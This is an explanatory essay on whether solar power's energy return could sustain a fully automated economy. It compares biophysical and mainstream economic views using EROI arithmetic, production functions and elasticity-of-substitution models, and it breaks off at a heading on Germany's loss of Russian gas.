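# Can solar power sustain an automated economy? Energy return, cost and the limits to growth

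## What energy return means and why it matters for an automated economy

A solar panel's energy return on investment, or EROI, is the ratio of the energy it produces to the energy used to make it. According to *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021), a guide from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS), around the oil crisis of 1973–74 the US Congress required assessments of new energy technologies to consider their potential to produce net energy. EROI also matters for whether solar power could supply an economy in which machines do most of the work that people do now, and whether that economy could keep growing on that supply.

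Today extra machines are of little use without workers to run them. A haulage firm with ten lorries and ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh lorry. Better equipment raises what each worker can produce, but the number of workers grows slowly and eventually limits output. Full automation is the assumption that machines can do all the work that production needs, including building more machines. The eleventh lorry would then drive itself, and something other than the number of workers would limit output. Energy is an obvious candidate because every machine uses it, but the limit could also be minerals, land or the time it takes to build a factory.

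### Energy, power and embodied energy

Energy is the capacity to do work, such as lifting a load or heating water. Power is the rate at which a device supplies or uses energy. A 1-kilowatt heater uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy in an hour and 3 kWh in three hours. Much of the technical literature uses megajoules (MJ) instead; 1 kWh is 3.6 MJ. Manufacturers rate solar panels by their power in strong standard light, but the energy a panel produces also depends on how much sunshine it gets. IEA PVPS's *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) gives a world average of 1,300 kWh a year for each kilowatt of rated power, so a 400-watt panel produces about 520 kWh a year on average.

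Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a thing, from raw material to finished product. In the same inventory, making a kilogram of silicon pure enough for solar cells takes about 53 kWh of electricity for purification and another 13 kWh to produce the slightly larger amount of raw silicon that goes into the purifier. The total of about 66 kWh doesn't include the energy embodied in the coke and chemicals or used for transport.

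### Energy return and net energy

EROI is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy used to build and run it. Net energy is what remains for other uses after the energy sector's own use. If an oil field delivers 100 barrels, and drilling, pumping, refining and transport use the energy of 10, its EROI is 10 and its net energy is 90 barrels.

Any EROI depends on a system boundary, the rule for which energy inputs count. Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers*, illustrate this with three invented fuels. Extracting 100 units of energy takes 1 unit for one fuel, 2 for another and 4 for the last, which gives EROIs of 100, 50 and 25. When they add 9 units to each for processing and delivery, the EROIs drop to 10, 9.1 and 7.7. The highest was four times the lowest and is now only about 30 percent above it. The EROI of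 crude oil at the wellhead is therefore a poor guide to that of petrol at the pump, and comparing it with the EROI of electricity at the socket is even more misleading.

The share of output that counts as net energy follows from the definition. Write E for the energy delivered and I for the energy invested, so that EROI = E/I. Net energy is E − I, and as a share of output it is

(E − I)/E = 1 − I/E = 1 − 1/EROI.

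| EROI | Net share of output | Output needed for 100 units of net energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 1,100 |

The energy sector consumes a share of its gross output equal to 1/EROI, so a drop in EROI matters much more when EROI is already low. A fall from 50 to 10 reduces the energy left for the rest of society by 8 percent of gross output. A fall from 3 to 2 reduces it by 17 percent, and a fall from 2 to 1.1 by another 41 percent. Above an EROI of about 10, the sector's own consumption is so small that even doubling it has little effect, while below about 3 the sector uses a third or more of everything it produces, and each further drop adds much more to that share. On a graph, net energy is nearly flat at high EROI and then plunges, reaching zero at an EROI of 1, where the sector consumes all the energy it produces.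 Analysts call this the net energy cliff.

Murphy and colleagues conclude from the shape of the curve that whether an EROI is 20, 30 or 40 matters much less than whether it exceeds some acceptable minimum. That minimum is disputed. Proposals for the lowest EROI that can sustain a modern society generally run from 3 to 10, a range in which the net share changes quickly, and Murphy and colleagues regard any exact threshold as hard to defend.

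### Payback time and speed

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy it took to build. A panel that took 500 kWh to build and produces 500 kWh a year has a payback time of one year.

For an energy source that needs almost no upkeep, EROI is about equal to its lifetime divided by its payback time. If a panel takes energy I to build, produces P each year and lasts L years, its EROI is P × L/I and its payback time is I/P, so their product is L. A panel with a one-year payback and a 25-year life therefore has an EROI of 25. If maintenance used just 1 percent of each year's output, the EROI would fall to 20. These figures are close to real ones. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives a payback time of about one year, depending on location, and a life of about 20 years.

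A flimsy panel that lasts only a year but has a payback time of ten days would have an EROI of 365/10, or about 36. Its net share would be 97 percent, compared with 96 percent for the durable panel, so the two would sit almost at the same point on the cliff diagram. But they would grow at very different rates in an economy that uses its panels to make more panels. The durable panel takes a year to produce the energy for one copy of itself, while the flimsy one takes ten days. The number of flimsy panels could therefore double 36 times in a year, turning one panel into about 69 billion.

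That calculation covers only energy, and assumes that factories turn electricity into panels instantly and never run short of silicon or space. But it separates two questions that discussions of EROI often confuse. EROI measures how much of a source's lifetime output is surplus. How fast the source can expand using its own output depends mainly on how soon it first produces a surplus, and a longer lifetime doesn't make that happen sooner.

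### Why a unit of electricity is not a unit of coal

A kilowatt-hour of electricity and a kilowatt-hour of heat in coal are the same amount of energy, but the electricity can do more work. An electric motor turns nearly all of the electricity it receives into motion. Coal has to be burned first, and an engine can convert at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of the heat into motion, where T_cold and T_hot are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. With steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 27 °C, the limit is 66 percent, and real power stations convert much less. A worked example from IEA PVPS assumes a coal plant that converts 34 percent of the coal's energy into electricity, so each unit of electricity takes about three units of energy in coal.

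Analysts therefore usually state the stage at which they measure energy. Primary energy is energy as found in nature, such as coal in the ground, before conversion losses. Useful energy is the motion, heat or light that does the job, after losses in the user's device. The fuels and electricity that people buy come between these two stages.

The same guidelines show that comparing coal's heat with solar's electricity can reverse their ranking. In the solar example, a ground-mounted system receives 1,700 kWh of sunlight per square metre a year for 30 years, converts 18 percent of it to electricity, and loses a fifth of that to ageing and equipment. Each square metre then delivers about 26,400 MJ of electricity over its life. Building, running and recycling it takes 3,130 MJ, so the ratio is about 8.4. In the coal example, a kilogram of coal yields 8.6 MJ of electricity, while mining, transport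 and the power station take 2.4 MJ, so the ratio is about 3.5. (The energy in the coal itself does not count as investment, because nobody diverted it from another use.) Measured in electricity, solar's ratio is more than twice coal's. Dividing the coal's 25.2 MJ of heat by the 2.3 MJ spent on getting it to the plant gives 11, which would wrongly suggest that coal has the better energy return.

The 3,130 MJ of investment are in primary energy and the output is in electricity, so both must be in the same unit before one is subtracted from the other. Analysts therefore often restate electricity as its primary-energy equivalent, the fuel that would have been needed to generate it. They divide the electricity by the efficiency of the local grid, which is about 0.3 where coal and gas plants dominate. This raises solar's energy return from 8.4 to 28 and coal's from 3.5 to 12. Murphy and colleagues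 argue that only converted figures belong on the net energy cliff. The conversion also changes payback times. The solar system above takes 3.6 years to match its investment if its output is counted as plain electricity, and just under 1.1 years if it is counted as primary-energy equivalent. Dividing the system's 30-year life by these payback times gives the energy returns of 8.4 and 28.

The converted figure depends on the grid as well as the panel. If the grid's efficiency rose to 0.7 because wind and solar had displaced most of the coal, the ratio would fall from 28 to 12 although the panel had not changed. For an economy in which panels power the factories that make panels, a more natural measure is electricity out divided by electricity in. If all the energy invested in the example had been used to generate electricity at an efficiency of 0.3, the factories would have received 939 MJ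 of electricity, and the ratio would again be 28. But some of the investment is fuel for furnaces and lorries. If electricity had to replace that fuel unit for unit, the ratio would be between 8.4 and 28.

None of these ratios measures whether an energy source will last. Coal seams run out regardless of their EROI, but sunlight does not, and IEA PVPS asks anyone comparing the two to state this difference.

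### How a solar panel is made

Nearly all panels today use crystalline silicon. Production starts with quartz, which is reduced with carbon in an electric furnace to raw silicon of 98 to 99 percent purity, using about 12 kWh per kilogram. This silicon is far too impure for solar cells, so chemical plants convert it into a gas, distil the gas, and deposit pure silicon from it onto rods heated to around 1,100 °C. This purification uses more energy per kilogram than any other step, about 53 kWh in the IEA PVPS inventory. *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study for the silicon producer Wacker, attributes about 60 percent of the electricity to the deposition. It also reports that Chinese industry cut its use from 71 kWh per kilogram in 2018 to 54.5 in 2024.

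The next plant melts the purified silicon and slowly pulls it into large single crystals, using another 13 kWh per kilogram. Wire saws square off the crystals and slice them into wafers 0.13 millimetres thick. Each cut turns a layer of silicon about 0.05 millimetres thick into dust. Manufacturers reuse little of this dust, but they melt the larger offcuts again. Chemical and heat treatment then turns each wafer into a working cell. Assemblers wire the cells together, seal them under glass and usually add an aluminium frame. The complete photovoltaic system also includes mounts, cables and an inverter, which converts the panel's direct current to the grid's alternating current.

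The inventory's quantities imply that one square metre of wafer requires roughly 6 kWh of electricity for raw silicon, 23 kWh for purification and 10 kWh for crystal growth. Making the cells adds 17 to 20 kWh per square metre, according to Stucki (2026) in *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*, but that entry is based on a 2018 cost study and may be out of date. These figures broadly fit the IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*, which reports that electricity provides 80 percent of the energy used to manufacture panels. It attributes most of that electricity to the production of purified silicon, crystals and wafers, because those stages need high and exact temperatures.

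Silicon is a small part of a panel's weight, however. A current panel with glass on both faces holds about 10 kilograms of glass and 0.3 kilograms of silicon per square metre, and its frame adds another kilogram of metal. Glass furnaces run hot day and night, and aluminium smelting is among the most electricity-intensive processes in industry, so counting only the energy used to make the silicon would miss a good part of the embodied energy. The inventory figures may also be somewhat too favourable. Götz, Deuber and colleagues (2026) compiled them from 83 factory assessments from French solar tenders, which reward low carbon emissions, and they warn that the sample may lean towards cleaner supply chains than the world average.

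### Three views of energy and growth

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what they imply for an automated economy. Some hold that surplus energy limits growth because everything a society does besides producing energy depends on it, so a society that relies on a source with a poor return will stagnate however capable its machines are. Others treat energy as one replaceable input among several, and expect scarcity to raise its price and firms to respond with better equipment, different products or other fuels. A third group, who think automated factories could multiply on solar power, consider the present return already ample and focus on how quickly machines can turn electricity into more panels and machines.

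Some of the disagreement is about history, mainly whether coal and oil caused industrial growth or merely accompanied it. Some is about measurement, including how much energy a panel returns and how much of that remains once the system includes batteries and a grid. Economists would also ask about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another in production. If it is below 1, a scarce input can cap output. If a solar economy does expand, the remaining questions are how fast it could double, whether panels would keep getting cheaper, how much energy the machines would need, and how much of that energy the Earth could supply.

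## The view that surplus energy limits economic growth

The economists and natural scientists who hold this view call their field biophysical or ecological economics. They argue that a society's net energy limits how much it can do. Better machines don't remove this limit, because a machine only converts energy into motion, heat or signals. A new technique therefore raises output only if there is energy to drive it.

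### Entropy and production

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen brought thermodynamics into the study of growth with *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). Energy never disappears, but each use makes it less useful. When a lorry burns a litre of diesel, all the fuel's energy ends up slightly warming the air and tarmac, and that heat cannot move another lorry. Entropy measures this dispersal, and the second law of thermodynamics implies that every real process increases it. Exergy is the part of energy that can still do work. Fuels and sunlight are almost entirely exergy, while lukewarm waste heat contains very little. Production uses up exergy, so it always needs a fresh supply.

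Georgescu-Roegen also proposed a separate law for the dispersal of matter. In *Energy, Entropy, Constraints, and Creativity in Economic Growth and Crises*, Kümmel and Lindenberger (2020) consider this law confusing because the second law already covers such dispersal. With enough exergy, an economy could recover much of the material it had scattered. Sunlight supplies exergy continually, so the second law alone doesn't imply that a solar economy must run down. The second law also doesn't specify how much output a unit of exergy can support, which later work in this field has tried to estimate.

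Leiva, Ramirez and Schramski (2018) link physics to production in *A theoretical framework to consider energy transfers within growth theory*. Goods are rearranged raw materials, and rearranging matter takes energy and something to transfer it, such as a worker, an engine or a computer. One machine can replace another, and oil can replace coal, but nothing can replace energy itself. Better designs reduce the energy a task requires, but only down to a physical minimum, such as the one set by the chemistry of making ammonia.

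A mechanical digger lets one person move as much earth as a large crew with shovels. An economist who counts only workers and equipment may attribute much of the gain to technological progress. Biophysical economists would point out that the digger burns diesel, and that later models do more digging per litre. They think much of what economists record as technological progress consists of using more energy and using it more efficiently.

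### A production function with energy in it

In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow found that growth in capital and labour explained only a small part of US economic growth. He attributed the rest, now known as the Solow residual, to technological progress. The physicist Reiner Kümmel and his colleagues have tried since 1982 to explain the residual by adding energy to the production function, the formula that relates output to inputs. Kümmel and Lindenberger (2020), in *Energy in Growth Accounting and the Aggregation of Capital and Output*, give his main version. If k, l and e are capital, labour and energy as multiples of their amounts in a base year, output is

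Y = Y₀ · e · exp[a(2 − (l + e)/k) + a·c(l/e − 1)].

Y₀ is output in the base year, when k, l and e all equal 1 and the exponent is zero. Doubling all three inputs leaves their ratios unchanged, so output doubles. The part multiplied by a represents automation. It raises output as capital grows relative to labour and energy, but with diminishing returns. The parameter c reflects how much energy the capital stock needs when it runs at full capacity, and it falls as machines become more efficient. Kümmel calls the function LinEx because output depends linearly on energy and exponentially on the ratios between inputs.

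If a is 0.2 and labour and energy stay at their base-year amounts, the exponent cannot exceed 0.4, however much capital the economy adds. Output therefore cannot rise by more than 49 percent, and extra machines without extra energy soon add almost nothing to it.

The weight of each input is its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. In the base year the formula gives elasticities of 2a for capital, a(c − 1) for labour and 1 − a − ac for energy. If a is 0.2 and c is 2, these are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Kümmel and Lindenberger report similar averages for Germany from fits to data for 1960–2013:

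| | Capital | Labour | Energy | "Creativity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German economy | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| German industry | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| US economy | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Typical share of costs | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | – |

The estimated weight of energy is six to thirteen times its share of costs, though most economists would consider the cost share the better guide. For German industry, the function accounts for about 99 percent of the variation in output. But its parameters can change over time, and the last column shows how much those changes add to growth. Kümmel and Lindenberger attribute them to creativity, meaning ideas, inventions and political decisions such as German reunification. They credit energy and creativity together with most of the growth that other economists ascribe to technological progress. So they have reduced the residual, but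 what they call creativity is still part of it.

Kümmel and Lindenberger's main example of energy's importance is the oil crisis of 1973–75. They report that US industry's energy use fell by more than 7 percent and its output by more than 5 percent. If energy's weight were 0.05, a 7 percent cut in energy use would lower output by only 0.35 percent. In German industry, energy use fell by over 8 percent and output by nearly 6 percent. With their weight of 0.64, the lost energy alone would explain a fall in output of about 5 percent.

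This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they estimated the weight from data that include those years. They also accept that energy use and output affect each other. In the financial crisis of 2007–09, for instance, customers bought less, so factories produced less and needed less energy. When energy use and output fall together, we can't tell from the size of the two falls how much an energy shortage would have reduced output.

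### Useful work in place of raw energy

Over a longer period, adding energy to the production function removes little of the residual. *Accounting for growth* (Ayres and Warr, 2005) compared US output from 1900 to 1998 with capital, labour and energy, and found that output had grown faster than all three. A production function in which doubling every input doubles output, such as LinEx, cannot reproduce that unless its parameters change over time.

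They then replaced energy with useful work, the motion, heat and electricity that machines and animals deliver after conversion losses. To estimate it, they sorted each year's fuel and animal feed by use and multiplied each amount by the efficiency of that use. Horses and mules, for example, turn about 4 percent of the energy in their feed into work. The fuel needed to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity fell by a factor of ten over the century, so useful work grew much faster than fuel consumption.

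Including useful work in the LinEx function reduced the mean squared error, a measure of the gap between calculated and actual output, from 34.5 to 0.9. The residual was close to zero for the years before 1975, but about 12 percent of growth after that remained unexplained. Ayres and Warr suspected that information technology accounted for part of it, and later explored that possibility in *Useful work and information as drivers of economic growth* (Warr and Ayres, 2012).

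This is the best evidence for the claim that technological progress is largely progress in using energy. But a more efficient turbine is still a technological advance, so the result shows which kind of technology mattered, not that a larger energy supply was enough. It also implies a looser limit than a fixed ratio of output to fuel would, because an economy can get more useful work from the same fuel as long as efficiency keeps improving. However, no engine can deliver more work than the exergy it receives.

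### Do rising series fit too easily?

Output, capital and energy use all rose for most of the twentieth century. Any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will appear closely related even if neither affects the other, and a formula with several adjustable parameters is even easier to fit to them. Critics can therefore dismiss the close fit of these functions as a result of shared trends.

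Biophysical economists have two replies. One is to test for cointegration, that is, whether rising series keep returning to a stable relationship or drift apart. Stresing and colleagues (2008), cited by Kümmel and Lindenberger, did this for Germany, Japan and the United States and obtained weights close to those from LinEx. The other is to compare year-to-year changes, which removes most of the trend. Durmaz, Rassekh and Thompson (2025), in *Total Factor Productivity with Energy as a Factor of Production*, did this with 74 years of US data. Adding energy doubled the share of variation that their production function explained, and reduced the average size and variability of the Solow residual.

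The objection also applies to the standard production function with only capital and labour. In *Putting Energy Back into Economics*, Keen (2023) found that one of the function's estimated weights turns negative when it is estimated from annual changes instead of trends, which would mean that using more of that input lowers output.

So energy and output are probably connected by more than a shared trend. But the annual changes don't settle which causes which, because a recession reduces energy use within months. In *Energy expenditure, economic growth, and the minimum EROI of society*, Fizaine and Court (2016) tested whether past US energy spending, as a share of GDP, helps to predict growth, and whether past growth helps to predict spending. For 1960–2010, they found that spending helped to predict growth but not the reverse. This is fairly good evidence that expensive energy slows growth,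 but weaker evidence on whether the quantity of energy fixes the level of output.

### How much energy return does a society need?

The ecologist Charles Hall, who developed the idea of EROI, has tried with his colleagues to find the lowest EROI at which a society can function. *What is the Minimum EROI that a Sustainable Society Must Have?* (Hall, Balogh and Murphy, 2009) starts with oil at the wellhead and adds the energy needed to refine, transport and use it, including the energy that goes into vehicles and roads. It concludes that the oil needs an EROI of about 3 to support road transport. This figure is based on a tally of the energy used, but it applies to oil-fuelled transport in the United States.

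Hall and his colleagues also suggested that a civilisation needs an EROI of about 5. Dupont, Germain and Jeanmart's *Estimate of the societal Energy Return on Investment (EROI)* calls that number "an educated guess, not a calculation". A later diagram by Lambert, Hall and others gives higher values, up to 14 for oil that supports a wider range of social needs. Its caption, reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *How much net energy return required to prevent collapse?*, calls some of the values "increasingly speculative".

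In *Energy, EROI and quality of life* (2014), Lambert, Hall and colleagues found that countries with a higher EROI tended to have better literacy, fewer underweight children and a higher score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. They found no further improvement above an EROI of about 20, or energy use of 150 gigajoules per person a year, but countries can survive with an EROI well below 20.

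Their way of calculating EROI also weakens the causal claim. As Dupont and colleagues describe it, they divide the energy a country can obtain for a dollar by the energy its economy uses to produce a dollar of GDP. This is roughly GDP divided by total spending on energy, so a country that spends 5 percent of its GDP on energy has an EROI of 20. But a country may spend a small share of its income on energy because it is already rich, and income is also part of the Human Development Index. The correlation would therefore appear even if a high energy return did nothing to make countries prosperous.

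Fizaine and Court derived their minimum from economic statistics. After allowing for investment, population and unemployment, they estimated that US growth falls to zero when energy spending reaches 11 percent of GDP. They converted this into an EROI of about 11. This is higher than the 9 or so that comes from dividing 1 by 0.11, because the conversion allows for energy companies' profits, which are not spending on inputs. At the time of their study, average energy prices would have had to double to reach the limit. The estimate uses fifty years of data from one country, including two severe oil shocks, so it may not hold elsewhere. An economy that needs half as much energy per dollar of output can pay twice the price before energy spending reaches the same share of GDP.

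Greater efficiency seems to have lowered the minimum EROI considerably. Dupont and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by Victor Court that it fell from just over 20 in 1900 to about 6 by the 1970s and has stayed there since. They also cite a 2017 model by Adam Brandt of an invented economy with four sectors. In that model, when EROI falls below about 5, the energy sector demands more capital than the other sectors can support.

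Dupont and colleagues themselves put the EROI of the world's energy system at 9.4 in 2018, below Fizaine and Court's minimum of 11, yet the world economy was growing. Feng and colleagues (2018) estimated that China's EROI fell from 11 in 1987 to 5.3 in 2012, while its economy grew very rapidly. These two estimates measure energy as delivered to users, whereas the minimum of 11 applies to primary energy, so they don't strictly contradict it. A threshold therefore means little unless its system boundary is stated. None of the thresholds applies directly to solar electricity, which avoids most of the losses involved in burning fuel. A modern economy surely needs an EROI well above 1, and probably one of several units, but the evidence doesn't support a precise cut-off.

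### Garrett's fixed link between wealth and energy

In *Can we predict long-run economic growth?* (2012), the atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett makes the stronger claim that civilisation needs a constant flow of energy to maintain everything it has accumulated. He defines wealth as the sum of all the world's past output, adjusted for inflation, with no deduction for wear or consumption, so a meal eaten in 1850 still counts because it sustained people whose work shaped the present. He finds that from 1970 to 2009 the world used about 7.1 watts of primary power for every thousand dollars of wealth (in 2005 prices), with a standard deviation of only 3 percent.

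If the ratio is constant, energy use must rise every year in which the world produces anything. World output in 2009 was 49.1 trillion dollars, which at 7.1 watts per thousand dollars would require about 350 gigawatts of additional power. The world would need another 350 gigawatts the following year even if GDP didn't grow. Greater efficiency could not prevent the rise in energy use, since a more efficient economy would accumulate more wealth and use more energy to sustain it.

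Scher and Koomey (2011), whom Garrett quotes, object that "economic systems are not the same as physical systems". Garrett replies, correctly, that civilisation is part of the physical universe, but no physical law makes energy use proportional to a running total of inflation-adjusted prices. The evidence is also weaker than the small deviation suggests. His figures imply that about half of the wealth in 2009 had accumulated before 1970, so the ratio depends heavily on sparse estimates of output that go back to the year 1. Both energy use and his measure of wealth only slightly more than doubled between 1970 and 2009, so two smooth series could have kept a nearly constant ratio by coincidence. Over the same years, energy use per dollar of annual output fell by about 30 percent.

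### Why automation might tighten the limit

Automation replaces workers with machines that take energy both to build and to run. Biophysical economists therefore expect it to make energy more of a constraint on production, whereas many people expect it to free production from its limits. A human body uses about 100 watts, and Garrett attributes only 4 percent of civilisation's energy use to human bodies. Replacing a worker doesn't save even those 100 watts, because the person still has to eat.

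Production already uses most of the energy supply. Dupont and colleagues estimate that in 2018 the energy sector used 11 percent of the world's final energy, directly or through the equipment and materials it used up. The rest of the economy used another 50 percent in the same ways. This left 39 percent for consumption and for adding to the stock of buildings and machines. If automation raised the 50 percent to 65 without increasing output, only 24 percent would remain. If the energy sector's share also rose to 20 percent, which corresponds to an EROI of 5, the remainder would shrink to 15 percent. Some supporters of this view expect the energy sector's share to rise this much, because they estimate solar's energy return to be far lower than is usually thought.

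Biophysical economists argue that automation can raise output only until energy becomes the scarcer input. According to Leiva and colleagues, the number of workers and machines limits growth when energy is plentiful, and energy limits it when energy is scarce. An economy that could build machines without limit would therefore move towards the point where energy limits growth.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, takes this view to its extreme in a thought experiment about machines far more capable than people. With advanced enough technology, an economy could recover scattered minerals and make substitutes for scarce biological products if it had enough energy. Shortages of many resources would then become a single shortage of energy. Firms might even keep human workers for jobs that don't need great strength or intellect if people took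 less energy to maintain than machines.

The fitted production functions describe economies in which people did much of the work, so they can't show how strongly energy would constrain growth under full automation. For a fully automated economy, Kümmel and Lindenberger point to a different version of LinEx, in which output depends linearly on capital instead of energy. The weight of 0.44 for energy in Germany therefore can't be assumed to apply to such an economy.

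In the model of Leiva and colleagues, growth ends because producers use the best energy sources first and then need more and more energy to obtain each additional unit. This is a good description of oil, since companies drill the easiest fields first, but it is less clear that it describes solar power. A second solar farm beside the first takes about as much energy to build and receives the same sunshine, so the energy needed to add each unit does not have to rise until good sites or easily mined materials run short.

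## The view that energy is one replaceable input among several

Most growth economists treat energy much like any other input. When it becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond by insulating buildings, buying more efficient machines, switching fuels or making goods that need less energy. Energy is only about 5 percent of total cost in a typical rich economy, and output per unit of energy has risen for decades. A shortage therefore makes an economy poorer, but they don't expect it to set a fixed limit on production.

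This argument is stronger for small changes than for large ones. The cost share is a good guide to the effect of using 1 percent less energy, but a poor guide to an economy in which machines multiply a hundredfold while the energy supply stays the same.

### Why a cost share can measure an effect on output

Suppose a bakery sells $1 million of bread a year and spends $50,000 on energy. With everything else unchanged, the owner would buy more energy if another dollar of it added more than a dollar's worth of bread, and cut back if it added less. She stops adjusting when the last dollar of energy adds exactly one dollar of bread. One percent more energy then costs $500 and adds about $500 of bread, which is 0.05 percent of sales. The output elasticity of energy is therefore 0.05, the same as its cost share.

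Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, use the general form of this result. In competitive markets, firms buy energy until its marginal product equals its price P, so ∂Y/∂E = P. Multiplying both sides by E/Y gives

(∂Y/∂E) · (E/Y) = PE/Y.

The left side is the output elasticity and the right side is energy's share of income. The result requires competition and firms that can freely vary how much energy they use.

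Kümmel and Ayres, whose production functions give energy a much larger weight, reply that firms don't have this freedom. A machine cannot use more energy than its designers intended, and firms cannot automate more work than current technology allows. Energy is so cheap compared with labour that firms would like to replace more workers with powered machines, but these limits stop them. Each limit adds a "shadow price" to the market price. The condition becomes ∂Y/∂E = P + s, where s is the shadow price of energy, so the elasticity can be far above the cost share. Kümmel and Lindenberger estimated a weight of 0.44 for Germany, which would make an extra unit of energy worth about nine times what firms pay for it.

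The logic is sound, but a limit on machine capacity works in only one direction. When every machine is running at full capacity, extra energy adds nothing, while a loss of energy leaves machines idle, so the cost share understates the damage from losing energy and overstates the benefit of gaining it. These limits also loosen over time, because a firm that can't change the design of last year's furnace can order a different one next year. If energy really were worth nine times its price, the firm would have a strong reason to do so. The reply is therefore more convincing for a sudden shortage than for growth over several decades.

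### When energy caps output

Economists often describe substitution with a production function in which the elasticity of substitution is constant:

Y = [(1 − a)X^ρ + a(BE)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

X is all other inputs combined, including the technology that makes them productive. E is energy, B is how efficiently the economy uses it, and a is energy's initial share of cost. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

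If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative. As X grows, X^ρ then shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears. What remains is

Y = [a(BE)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = a^(1/ρ) · BE.

No amount of X can raise output above this level. X includes better robots and cleverer management as well as more factories, so the cap applies to these technological gains too. Suppose Y, X and BE all equal 1 today and a is 0.05. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the cap is 1/0.05, or 20 times today's output. With an elasticity of 0.2, ρ is −4 and the cap is the fourth root of 20, or about 2.1 times today's output.

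| Elasticity of substitution | Output if other inputs grow tenfold | Cap on output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 8.9 | none |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the function becomes Y = X^0.95 · (BE)^0.05, which has no cap, so enough machines could produce any output from a tiny amount of energy. That can't be true of steelmaking or freight, which have physical minimum energy requirements, so an elasticity of 1 is at best an approximation over a limited range.

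The cap is proportional to BE, so if BE grows by 3 percent a year, the cap does too, and output cannot grow faster than that indefinitely. This limit matters most if X can grow very quickly, as it might if machines replaced workers, the case that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Such an economy would need its energy supply or energy efficiency to grow almost as fast as its stock of machines.

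In this function energy's share of income is a(BE/Y)^ρ, which approaches 100 percent as output approaches the cap. At an elasticity of 0.5, the share rises from 5 percent today to 34 percent when other inputs have grown tenfold. If the price of energy reflects its marginal product, energy's small share today implies that the economy is some way from this kind of limit. But the distance can be short when the elasticity is very low. At 0.02, output would need to rise by only about 6 percent, with B and E unchanged, for nearly all income to go to energy.

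### How easily can other inputs replace energy?

Within a year, capital and labour can hardly replace fossil energy at all. Hassler and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour from annual US data for 1949–2009. For each possible elasticity, they used data on output, energy use and prices to infer how energy efficiency must have changed, then chose the elasticity that made the inferred changes in technology as smooth as possible. At an elasticity of 0.8, efficiency would have had to rise by 350 percent in one year in the 1990s, which makes no sense as technological change. The best fit was 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

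*Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change* reports a similar result from a different method. Because energy prices and energy use affect each other, Känzig and Williamson used price changes caused by disruptions to oil supply, which are unlikely to reflect sudden changes in US technology. Their quarterly estimate of the elasticity, from data for 1976–2022, is 0.026, and their alternative specifications give values between 0.006 and 0.045. Both studies assume that the price of energy equals its marginal product, an assumption that Kümmel and Ayres reject. But the studies' low elasticities agree with the biophysical economists' claim that an economy with a given set of machines needs a nearly fixed amount of energy.

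Mainstream economists therefore rely mainly on what happens over longer periods. Känzig and Williamson describe an older literature that found considerably more substitution in the long run. When energy is expensive, firms replacing their equipment choose equipment that uses less of it. Hassler and colleagues found that fossil energy's share of US income was about 3 percent in 1949, rose sharply after the 1973 oil shock, fell after 1981 and rose again from the late 1990s, with no obvious long-run trend. An elasticity of 1 would keep the share stable, so they couldn't rule out that value for the very long run, but sixty years of data with two large price swings are not enough to establish it.

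### Energy-saving innovation after the oil shocks

The same data suggest how an elasticity near zero in the short run could become much higher later. Hassler and colleagues calculated that energy-saving technology, the B in the formula above, improved by only 0.15 percent a year between 1949 and 1973, while the price of fossil fuel was falling. From 1973 to 2009 it improved by 2.44 percent a year. Within that period, it improved by 3.69 percent a year until 1981, while prices were high, and by 1.80 percent a year between 1982 and 1998, while they were falling.

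They interpret this as directed technical change, in which firms aim their research at whichever input has become expensive. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), the published version of the work, concludes that consumption could keep growing even if energy prices rose forever, and that energy would take a modest share of income. The 2012 version put energy's long-run share at about half of income if oil was the only energy source. If coal or a renewable source was available as an alternative, the share was just under 30 percent and consumption grew by almost 2 percent a year. Both versions conclude that growth can continue, but energy's predicted share of income depended heavily on the details of the model.

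Energy-saving research takes engineers away from other work. Hassler and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of growth in energy-saving technology went with about 0.8 points less growth in the technology that saves capital and labour. Känzig and Williamson found only a weak relationship between the two overall, but they also found that a jump in energy prices slowed other innovation and lowered output for years.

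Känzig and Williamson also doubt that prices were the main cause of the efficiency gains. They attribute about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years to energy price shocks, and a larger part to advances unrelated to prices. They suggest government efficiency programmes such as Energy Star as one source of these advances. However, they define this second category as the disturbance that best explains what remains after removing the effects of prices and of other technology, so it is partly a residual and could include many things besides inventions.

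A more basic problem is that B is almost identical to output divided by energy use when the elasticity is close to zero. Its rise shows that the United States got more output from each unit of fossil energy, but some of this gain could come from changes in what the country produced. Känzig and Williamson found that neither the shift towards services nor the growth of renewables could account for the change after 1970. But their measure of energy use covers fuel burned in the United States and leaves out the energy that other countries used to make American imports.

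### Germany's loss of Russian gas

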